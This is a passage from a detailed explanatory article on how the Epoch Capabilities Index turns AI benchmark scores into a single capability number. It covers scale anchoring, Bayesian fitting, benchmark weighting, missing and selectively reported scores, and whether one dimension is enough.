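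Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, but the scores do not completely determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each *C* − *D*, and so every predicted score, the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore conventions, much like those of the Celsius scale.

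In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fixed them with one benchmark, WinoGrande, which they gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch now uses two models as anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*_Sonnet) / (*C*_GPT-5 − *C*_Sonnet)

The anchors' scores are fixed by construction, so any uncertainty about how capable the anchors are passes into the other models' scores. For example, suppose that before rescaling, the anchors Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are at 0 and 2, and a new model is at 3. The new model's ECI is 160. If better data moved GPT-5 down to 1.9, its ECI would still be 150, but the new model's would rise to 161.6. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, so it matters more for the latest models than for those between 130 and 150.

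### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, which finds the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a mild penalty on large parameter values to keep the estimates stable. Their error bars show how far a capability estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse. The bars are a useful check on sensitivity, but they don't give the probability that the true value lies inside them.

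Least squares also treats a 5-point miss in the same way everywhere on the scale. Yet scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so missing by 5 points when the prediction was 98% is stronger evidence that something is off. Epoch's current version deals with this by assuming that scores follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If *p* is the expected score, the standard deviation is

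2*σ*√(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *σ* is the benchmark's noise level at *p* = 50%. With a *σ* of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%.

Epoch estimates the noise *σ* separately for each benchmark, starting from an assumption that 10 points is typical. For a model that scores 50%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on a test of 500 independent questions, and 10 points on a test of only 25. For long benchmarks, most of the noise must therefore come from other sources, such as differences in how evaluators ran the test or skills that a single capability number does not capture.

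The current version is Bayesian, so it starts with broad assumptions about which values are plausible and uses the scores to narrow them down. Epoch AI initially treats all capability and difficulty values within a wide range as equally likely, and it uses no information about a model's release date, developer or computing power. A normal run produces at least 4,000 possible answers, each with a value for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch reports the mean of a model's capability values as its ECI, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

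One can compare two models by subtracting the second model's capability from the first's in each possible answer and counting how often the difference is positive. If it is positive in 97% of them, there is a 97% probability that the first model is better, assuming the statistical model is right.

The intervals depend on the assumptions that one capability drives all the scores, that every benchmark follows the same type of curve, and that errors on different benchmarks are independent. Like Anthropic's intervals, they would not widen if all the benchmarks shared a flaw.

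### How a fitted model weights benchmarks

Epoch AI says that the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks with the most signal, and the formulas above show approximately what that means. Nobody at Epoch sets a weight for each benchmark.

1. If capability rises by one point, the expected score rises by *ap*(1 − *p*). This is the steepness of the S-curve at that point.

2. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is 4*σ*²*p*(1 − *p*).

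3. Dividing the standard deviation by the steepness gives the error bar, in ECI points, that one would get from this benchmark alone. The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error bar, which here is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*) / (4*σ*²).

The weight therefore grows with the square of the slope, shrinks as the noise increases, and is greatest when the expected score is 50%. This is an approximation because it treats the difficulties and slopes as known, but the fit also estimates them.

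For ARC-AGI and WeirdML, assuming both are equally noisy, the formula gives these results:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML | Weight of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% | 1.4 |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 155 | 88% | 68% | 3.3 |
| 165 | 98% | 83% | 0.76 |

At 145.4, the puzzles have almost seven times as much influence as the machine-learning tasks. At 165, they have less, because the model gets nearly all of them right and its score is a poor measure of how much better it could do. The weights also depend on each benchmark's noise level. If WeirdML had half the noise of ARC-AGI, each figure in the last column would fall to a quarter of its value.

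*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same effect by treating benchmarks as instruments that work best within a certain range. Its calculations, which use Epoch's public code, give an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 for a model that scores 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and 176 ± 4 for one that scores 95%. These figures assume that noise is constant, which is, according to the post, a poor assumption near the ends of the curve. Under Epoch's current rule for noise, the second error bar would be about ± 1.7, so benchmarks still become less informative as they saturate, but more gradually.

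Epoch AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, called the index's weighting "difficulty-based task weighting", which is a little misleading. A very hard benchmark has almost no influence on the estimate for a weak model, because the model would score near zero whether it was slightly or extremely weak. Benchmarks near the model's own level have the most influence, especially if they have steep slopes. For the newest models, these will usually be hard benchmarks.

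A producer cannot easily adjust statistical weights to favour a particular model, but these weights do not reflect what people care about. ARC-AGI's large weight, for example, does not reflect a judgement that visual puzzles are seven times as important as machine-learning code. A steep slope might even be a bad sign. If several developers started training for a benchmark at about the same time, scores could jump from 20% to 80% within a generation of models, and the fit could then give the benchmark a steep slope and more weight.

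Users who disagree with the result can change it. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code, and Ho and colleagues suggest giving more weight to benchmarks that a user finds reliable or relevant. Choosing weights this way brings back the judgement that the fitted model seemed to avoid, but makes it visible.

### The splitting problem

The ECI uses one average score per benchmark rather than answers to individual questions. MMLU, an exam with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as a single number, as does a benchmark with a few dozen tasks. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they wanted to include as many kinds of task as possible.

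The drawback is that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a model has results on four equally informative benchmarks. Three suggest an ECI of 150 and the fourth suggests 158, so the combined estimate is 152. If someone splits the fourth benchmark into two similar halves that each suggest 158 and publishes them separately, the estimate rises to 153.2, although the model has answered no new questions.

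Estimating each benchmark's noise separately does little to stop a benchmark from gaining weight when it is split in two. A 500-question benchmark with a noise level of 10 points has a variance of 100, of which about 5 comes from chance in the answers. Splitting it doubles that part to 10 in each half and leaves the other 95 unchanged, so each half has a variance of 105. Together, the halves would have about 1.9 times the weight of the original. The fit would also produce intervals that were too narrow, because it would treat errors common to both halves as independent.

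The four FrontierMath entries on Epoch's list differ in difficulty, so they are not duplicates, but a model that is unusually good at this style of maths could have that strength counted several times. The problem also affects versions of the index made outside Epoch. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which estimates four skills instead of Epoch's single capability, lists the use of benchmark averages as a limitation.

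Fitting the model to individual questions, as CAISI does, would solve this problem, because the same 500 questions would have the same influence however people grouped them. But long benchmarks would then have more influence than short ones. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so without adjustment, the factual questions could easily outweigh the command-line tasks. The producer would have to decide how much a task that takes an agent hours should count compared with a question it can answer in a sentence.

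### How much the choice of benchmarks matters

Ho and colleagues tested this by refitting the model 100 times, each time dropping a random subset of benchmarks. They then measured how fast capability rose per year on their original scale, where the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about one unit. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. In 95% of the runs, the figure was between 0.43 and 0.64.

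This is fairly reassuring about the overall trend. No small group of benchmarks seems to be responsible for it, though the pace could plausibly be a fifth faster or slower than the headline figure. It is weaker evidence about the ranking of individual models, which can change much more than a trend based on many of them. Dropping benchmarks at random also preserves the mix of subjects. If half the benchmarks are about maths and coding, about half of those that remain will be too, so a bias towards these subjects would show up in every run.

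A more demanding test is to remove a whole type of benchmark. Ho and colleagues separated benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had published a result from those on which none had, reasoning that developers would be more likely to optimise for the first group. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. At 0.55 units a year, that is less than three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size. But with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

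### Whether equal gaps mean equal amounts of capability

Epoch intends a 10-point rise in the ECI to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Whether it is depends partly on the link function, the curve that connects capability to scores. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they expected scores to level off near 0% and 100% and rise roughly in a straight line in between. They also tried a straight line that stops abruptly at both ends.

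The two versions fitted the data about equally well, which gives little reason to prefer either one. The clipped straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.868), and the S-curve for 86.4%. Two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC, slightly favoured the S-curve.

But the straight line and the S-curve can differ on which of two advances was bigger. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on a benchmark. On the straight line, the first step is larger, at 25 points against 20. On the S-curve, the second step is about 1.7 times as large as the first, because each point gained near the top of the curve requires a larger increase in capability. The difference should be smaller with many overlapping benchmarks, because most models will have some scores in the middle of the range, where the curves are similar.

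More generally, benchmark results cannot determine the relative sizes of steps on the ECI. Suppose a new scale doubled a model's score for every 10 ECI points, so that 130 became 1, 140 became 2, 150 became 4 and 160 became 8. Every model would keep its rank, but the steps from 130 to 140 and from 150 to 160, which are equal on the ECI, would now differ by a factor of four. With the link function adjusted to match, every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which scale was correct.

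Lewis uses this kind of problem to argue that AI capability has no good *y*-axis, because we can put models in order but cannot measure the distances between them. Lewis does not think the choice between common link functions matters very much. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with models' ranks on it, so a graph of progress looks similar if it uses only the ranks.

On this argument, the more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Under Epoch's formula, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same increase in capability as going from 73% to 88%. The formula requires this to hold for chess puzzles, physics questions and software tasks alike. If the curves can have different shapes, the scores no longer determine the distances between models. The most we can then do is something like Mokken scaling, a method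 from psychology that ranks test-takers without claiming to measure the gaps between them.

Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions might not be a linear scale of capability. Lewis compares this to football. We can measure exactly how fast a player runs, and running faster helps, but footballing ability doesn't increase in proportion to speed.

In a version of the fit that included older data, Ho and colleagues estimated a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1 unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though many people had found the first advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second advance less striking, or that the data on early models was too sparse. Lewis thinks the distances come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was never much reason to expect them to match people's impressions.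 It is hard to see what evidence would settle this, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that equal steps on the scale are equally impressive.

### Converting an index back into benchmark scores

The best reply to Lewis is to use the ECI to predict scores on actual benchmarks instead of relying on distances between ECI values. Epoch AI calculates these expected scores by putting an ECI value into the formula along with a benchmark's difficulty and slope. The scores are easy to interpret, and they would be the same on any rescaled version of the index, including the doubling scale above.

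Observed scores show why this is useful. The ones below come from an earlier version of the ECI with 39 benchmarks:

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (advanced maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

Both steps are about 10 ECI points. On competition maths, the first brought a gain of 62 percentage points and the second only 18. On FrontierMath, the first brought 6 percentage points and the second 18. Someone who wanted help with school competitions would have noticed the first step much more, while a research mathematician might have noticed only the second. Neither would learn this from the ECI gains alone.

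The conversion does not justify the claim that ECI points are equal units of capability, but for most purposes they don't need to be. Someone who wants to say that one release was a bigger advance than another can name the benchmarks on which it made a bigger difference. That claim is easier to check, and readers can decide whether they care about those benchmarks.

Expected scores can still be quite wrong for a particular model. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking (ECI 136.2) scored 22% on the OTIS test, while a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (ECI 136.4) scored 51%. If a model has been tested on the benchmark that matters to someone, its actual score is a better guide than the one its ECI implies.

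## Handling missing scores

Most models have never been tested on most benchmarks. The dataset behind Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about 19%, or roughly seven per model.

Larger collections are missing an even greater share of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathers public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but these cover only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Merging near-duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few results raised coverage to 23.3%, leaving 84 models and 133 benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of model pairs in Every Eval Ever, a community-run store of evaluation results, have no benchmark in common.

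An index can handle many missing scores if their absence is unrelated to what the scores would have been, but the two are often related.

### Why scores are missing

Statisticians distinguish three cases. Scores are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to the models and their results, for example if a server failure wiped out a tenth of an evaluator's data. The remaining scores are then a fair sample, so the only effect is more uncertainty.

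Scores are confusingly called *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. Age is a common reason for such gaps, since a model that its developer withdrew in 2024 could not be tested on a 2026 benchmark. Cost and access also cause gaps. An evaluator on a budget may run an expensive benchmark only on models from large companies, and outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps in-house. These gaps can badly distort a simple average, but a method that accounts for the visible differences can correct for them.

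Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even among models with the same observed data. For example, a developer might run 20 benchmarks and publish only the 12 most flattering results.

Researchers can't tell from the available scores whether the others are missing at random or missing not at random, because that depends on the values of the missing scores. Kearns dropped 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard because their results were incomplete, after finding no relationship between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance. This was reasonable for 4% of the sample, though the gaps could still have been related to the missing scores themselves.

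In a fitted index like the ECI, missing scores do little harm when a model's overall capability alone determines which ones are missing, because the fit estimates that capability anyway. For example, the index loses little if a weak model is never tested on research-level maths. Missing scores distort the index when they are missing because the model did better or worse than its capability would predict. If a developer hides a strong model's one bad coding result, for instance, the model's index score goes up.

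### Testing everything, or keeping only complete results

The safest remedy is to run every test on every model. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) did this for 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, using the same software throughout. But their main analysis left out reasoning models, partly because they cost so much to run. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they are now the ones people most want to compare.

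A cheaper version is to ask each new model a few well-chosen questions. After 16 questions, Krumdick and colleagues could predict a model's scores on 112 tasks it had not taken with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With GPT-4o, a typical question from a set about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. When they took price into account in choosing questions, models had to process only 22,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 141,000 to reach the same accuracy. The method still needs a group of earlier models that have answered all the questions.

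The opposite approach is to discard every model with a missing score. This wastes most of the data and assumes that models with complete results are typical of the rest. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's grid, at most 42 models had results on the same 4 benchmarks. That number fell to 11 for 7 benchmarks and to 6 for 13 benchmarks. Six models are too few to build an index on, and they would probably be well-known models.

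### Filling the gaps with predictions

Benchmark scores are correlated, so a model's missing score can often be estimated from its other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, starts from the model's general performance and the benchmark's typical scores, then adds a correction based on two underlying factors. They tested it by hiding half of each model's known scores and trying to recover them, with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed results had them in the right order 92% of the time.

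Predictions of missing scores are more accurate when more of a model's other scores are known. In a test on 27 models, which used each model's known scores and data only on models released earlier, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is an artefact, because the test counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten would automatically make 40% of the errors zero.

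Helm and colleagues also use the text of models' answers, but their predictions get worse when data is scarce. With ten models to learn from, reducing the share of tasks each model had taken from half to a fifth raised the average error from 8.1 to 10.8 points on one collection of benchmarks and from 12.0 to 17.1 on another.

All these tests hide published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which presents another prediction method, notes that naturally missing entries have no true values to check predictions against. If developers withhold bad results, a method trained on the published ones will probably fill the gaps with scores that are too high, and these tests won't reveal the error.

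Predicted scores add no new evidence about a model. Suppose a model has 5 real scores and an index predicts the other 54. The model's capability estimate still depends on those 5 results, but a fit that treated all 59 scores as real would give it a much narrower uncertainty interval. A model with unusual strengths would also look more ordinary than it is.

Predictions are more useful for deciding which tests to run next. BenchPress gives a 90% interval for each prediction, so an evaluator can spend money on the tests whose scores are most uncertain. For published results, *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, EvalEval's guide to a shared format for evaluation data, sensibly treats a blank as "not reported" and does not replace it with a guess.

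A producer can also publish a provisional estimate until it has run its own tests. This works only if readers can tell the estimates from the measurements. Artificial Analysis labelled some of its index scores, especially for older models, as estimates pending independent evaluation, but its data feed did not clearly mark them. After someone used the feed in a forum post about trends, YafahEdelman, a researcher at Epoch AI, objected that the early part of the trend lines came from "a source we know nothing about". The objection seems right, although Epoch produces a competing index.

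### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Epoch AI leaves the gaps in the ECI's data empty and relies on shared models to link the benchmarks. This small grid shows how the calculation works:

| | Old test | New test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 50% | – | 50% |
| Model B (2024) | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Model C (2026) | – | 73% | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the old test has a difficulty of 130. With this slope, the ECI formula gives an expected score of 50% to a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty, 73% to a model 10 points above it, and 27% to a model 10 points below.

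1. Model A scored 50% on the old test, so its capability is 130.
2. Model B scored 73% on the old test, so its capability is 140.
3. Model B scored 27% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability, at 150.
4. Model C scored 73% on the new test, so its capability is 160.

Models A and C are 30 points apart, although they have no test in common. The plain average is the same for A and B because it does not adjust for the harder test that B attempted.

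The actual fit also has to estimate the slopes. A single score can't determine both a difficulty and a slope, so placing a new test requires at least two shared models of different capability.

If two groups of benchmarks have few models in common, one unusual result can shift the estimates for a whole group. Suppose the new test's difficulty is really 140, and model B scored 27% instead of 50% because its developer had neglected the skill the test measures. The calculation would still put the test at 150 and model C at 160, when C's true capability is 150. Every other model that had taken only the new test would also be rated 10 points too high. With four shared models, one such result would shift the group by only about 2.5 points. Averaging would not help if all four models' results were distorted in the same way, for example because they had all seen the old test's questions in training.

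A poor link distorts comparisons within a group less than comparisons between groups, because it shifts all of the group's scores together. An index could therefore rank this year's models correctly but misstate how far the field has come since 2023. With no shared models, the scores would not determine the distance between the groups, and any estimate would come from the fit's starting assumptions. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on Epoch AI, sparse links are also why Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

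Shared models link two sets of scores well only if evaluators tested the models in comparable ways. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines two leaderboards that both used the MMLU exam. One recorded whether each answer was right, and the other recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. The paper acknowledges that differences in how the leaderboards ran the exam may violate the assumption it relies on to combine them.

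Linking usually does much better than averaging when models have taken tests of different difficulty. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products that had faced different mixes of six kinds of attack, with a third of the results missing. The plain average ranked the third-best product first because that product had faced easier attacks. A fitted IRT model recovered the true order.

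This test favoured IRT. Kang generated the results from the same type of curve that the model then fitted, and whether a score was missing depended on how hard the attack was, not on how well the product had done against it. Kang warns that scores missing not at random could still bias the estimates.

### Which models the ECI lets in

Ho and colleagues required every model to have at least four scores. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after correcting for guessing and known errors in the benchmarks, because extreme scores are poor evidence of a model's exact level.

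The rule favours well-known, widely tested models. It tends to exclude new, obscure or specialised models, and models that are too weak or too strong for most of the benchmarks they were tested on. A very capable new model could have plenty of results and still not qualify until someone tested it on harder benchmarks. Epoch also excludes all models from before 2023 because there is too little data on them.

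Epoch keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including the extreme ones. This is important for weak models, because dropping their near-zero results and keeping their better ones would be a form of selective reporting.

When Ho and colleagues lowered the minimum number of scores a model needed, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out much higher or lower than expected. An estimate based on four scores can still be very uncertain. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval was about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and about 17 points wide for Qwen3-Max (140.5 to 157.8).

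Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across settings, but only if those results share a model name and release date.

This favours models that are slow or expensive at their best, and models with many settings. Models with more settings also have more chances of a lucky high score. Suppose a model has four equally good settings, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the four will be about 3 points above the average. Near 50% on a test with a slope of 0.1, that corresponds to about 1.2 ECI points, which a model with only one setting would not gain.

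A model's highest scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so its ECI may reflect a combination of settings that nobody can use at once. That is acceptable for estimating what the model could do at its best, which is often the right question for assessing dangerous capabilities. It is less helpful to a company that will run the model on its default setting.

### Why new, very hard benchmarks look even harder

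Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores were near zero, where the S-curve is flat.

Suppose the best model so far has a capability of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 169 if its slope is 0.2, or about 189 if its slope is 0.1. Both pairs of values fit the score equally well, and weaker models with scores near zero would barely help distinguish them. A model with a capability of 160 would help more, because its expected score would be 13% in the first case and 5% in the second.

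When scores are near zero, the fit is more likely to overestimate a benchmark's difficulty than to underestimate it, because such scores rule out an easy benchmark but do little to limit how hard it could be. Practical problems can also inflate the estimate, for example when several AI agents score zero because they can't start the test software.

Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty starts to matter when a model gets a decent score. The first model to reach 30% could look better than it is, though its other results would limit the error. As more models do well, the estimated difficulty should fall, and the first model's ECI may fall with it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores can shift slightly even for models whose data has not changed.

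### How selective reporting changes a score

Much of the public data comes from developers, who have an interest in publishing their best results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one place that roughly half of their scores came from the model's own developer, and in another that roughly four in five did.

There is some direct evidence of manipulation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Such a set of scores does not describe any single model.

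Outside evaluators also tend to get lower scores than developers in the cases people cite. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the example of an early Gemini model, for which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU and outside researchers found 65.2%. But a gap like this doesn't necessarily mean the developer misreported its score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. After correction for guessing, these scores become 53% and 40%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference would be about 5 ECI points.

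Selective reporting can inflate an estimate even if every published score is accurate. Imagine a model with a true capability of 145, whose developer runs many tests with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. The expected score is 50%, but by chance each result is either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. A score of 60% implies a capability of

145 + ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1 ≈ 149

and a score of 40% implies about 141. If the developer publishes everything, the errors cancel out and the estimate is 145. If it publishes only the 60% results, the estimate is 149.

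Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the 4-point bias equals three to four months of progress. The error bars would not reflect this bias, because the published scores are consistent with one another. Publishing more such scores would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The bias would fall to about 2 points if half the scores came from independent evaluators who published everything. It distorts comparisons mainly when some developers are more selective than others. If all developers were equally selective, the fit would treat the tests as about 4 points easier, and the models would keep their relative positions.

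Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick their scores. Its main protection is running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. Only 14 of its 59 benchmarks are in the developer-reported group, and 13 of those date from 2022 or earlier. Selective reporting is therefore most likely to distort the scores of older models, which depend more on those benchmarks.

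### Testing for inflated scores

Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers publicise with benchmarks they don't, partly to test for selective reporting. The gap was 0.12 units in favour of the publicised benchmarks, which is about 3 points on today's ECI scale.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, they made 100 random divisions for each benchmark they used to fix the scale. The *p*-value is the share of random divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

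This is weak evidence either way about whether developers' scores are inflated. A bias of 3 points is not much smaller than the one in the example above. If the gaps from random divisions were roughly normally distributed, the gap from the actual division would have needed to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to pass the usual 5% threshold. A true effect of that size would have passed only about half the time. However, the result makes it unlikely that publicised benchmarks overstated capabilities by as much as a year of progress on average.

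More benchmarks would make the test more sensitive but would not fix some of its other problems. The test averages over models, so a large bias at one company could be hard to see. Publicised benchmarks may also cover different subjects from the others, so a gap in scores could reflect what models are good at rather than bias. Epoch itself ran at least three of the nine publicised benchmarks, including FrontierMath, so developers could not have hidden bad results on them. For those, the test can detect training aimed at the benchmark but not selective reporting.

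A more direct test would be to run the new model on the benchmarks that its developer left out of the launch announcement. If the model consistently scored lower on them than its published results predicted, that would be good evidence of selective reporting. An evaluator could also rerun the published benchmarks to check whether differences in test settings explain the gap.

### What an index should publish

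An index should show how many benchmark scores it has for each model and where they came from, including how many came from the developer. The number of scores alone is not enough, because ten scores near 100% may be less informative than four near 50%.

Each score should have an interval. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses IRT, publishes a 95% interval for every model, and the interval narrows as the model completes more of the informative questions. Since intervals don't reveal selective reporting, the producer should also refit the index under other reasonable rules, such as leaving out developer-reported scores, using default settings instead of the best ones, or raising the minimum number of results.

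Zeng and Papailiopoulos do something similar for their grid. They usually require at least 15 results per model and 8 per benchmark. Requiring 16 per benchmark instead leaves 53 models and 53 benchmarks, but 48% of the grid is filled, up from 23%. They report similar prediction errors across the rules they tried, which is more reassuring than a result from one rule alone.

For an index like the ECI, the published entries for two imaginary models might look like this:

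| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score and 90% interval | 152 (150–154) | 152 (145–159) |
| Benchmarks taken, out of 59 | 31 | 6 |
| Scores between 10% and 90% | 22 | 4 |
| Scores reported by the developer | 3 | 4 |
| Score without developer-reported results | 152 | Too few results |
| Score on default settings | 150 | 152 |

Both models have a headline score of 152, but most of model Y's results come from the company that sells it. Someone choosing between them should wait for a few independent tests of model Y, or run some.

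## Testing whether one number is enough

Under the ECI formula, an AI model with higher capability than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whether the subject is chess or physics. If the weaker model scores higher on a benchmark, then under the formula this can only be due to chance or to something peculiar to that benchmark. The single number is therefore an approximation, and researchers have several ways to check how much information it loses.

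### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the usual way to estimate how many underlying abilities a set of scores reflects. It starts from the correlations between benchmarks. Here are some imaginary ones:

| | Maths | Physics | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Physics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Office work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

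All the correlations are positive, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of what the scores have in common. Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly it depends on the factor, and the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The best single factor for this table gives every benchmark a loading of about 0.77, which predicts a correlation of 0.6 for every pair. This prediction is 0.2 too low for maths with physics and for coding with office work, and 0.1 too high for the other four pairs. A second factor could remove these errors by separating maths and physics from coding and office work.

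The strength of a dimension is its eigenvalue, the variance along it when each benchmark contributes one unit. The eigenvalues here are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which add to 4. The first dimension therefore accounts for 70% of the variance, even though the table has two obvious clusters.

Analysts use several rules to decide how many factors to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, they keep factors with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor below that accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. In parallel analysis, they generate random data of the same size and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would usually produce.

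Both rules would keep just one factor here. The second factor's eigenvalue, 0.8, is below the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1. It is also below the parallel analysis threshold, however many AI models are in the sample, because that threshold falls toward 1 as the sample grows but stays above it.

Yet the second factor helps predict models' physics scores. The plain average of the other three benchmarks explains 49% of the variation in those scores, and separating maths from coding and office work raises this to 66%. A single number can therefore leave out useful information even when one factor passes the rule.

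Published percentages also depend on the method used. Factor analysis divides up only the variance that benchmarks share, while principal component analysis (PCA), a closely related method, also includes each benchmark's own noise. In factor analysis, the first factor's percentage depends on how many factors the analyst extracts, and if there is only one, it accounts for 100% by definition.

### Why positive correlations are not enough

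Benchmarks can all correlate without any general ability behind them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews several explanations psychologists have proposed for the same pattern in people. In Godfrey Thomson's theory from 1916, each test draws on a sample from a large set of small skills, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent and equally important skills, none of them a general ability, and each benchmark uses 60 of them at random. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, the same as the average correlation in the table above.

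According to another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help each other develop, as learning to read helps a child learn maths. Under theories like these, a general factor is a fair summary of someone's test results but does not cause them.

AI models' scores on different tests correlate partly because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Newer models tend to be larger, use more training compute and benefit from better methods. Two skills could be unrelated among models of the same age and still correlate strongly in a sample that covers several years.

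In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. Even if the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, their scores would have a correlation of √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the correlation was 0.47, and the first component's share of the variance across five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. These figures are rough because there are only 19 models, but release date seems to explain only part of the general factor.

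Psychologists face the same problem with children. Older children are better than younger ones at reading, arithmetic and drawing, so a sample of children aged 5 to 15 would show a very strong general factor. IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age. Whether to compare AI models only with others released around the same time depends on the purpose. A measure of how far AI has come since 2023 should include the improvement that comes with release date. Someone choosing between two models from the same month should look at what can be learned from the scores after that improvement is removed.

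### The evidence for one dimension

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a coding test is almost as good a guide to its rank on a maths test as to its rank on another coding test. The small difference between the two correlations supports using a single index, though it is also weak evidence that the categories measure different things.

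Epoch warns that these correlations depend heavily on which models each benchmark covers. Its results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

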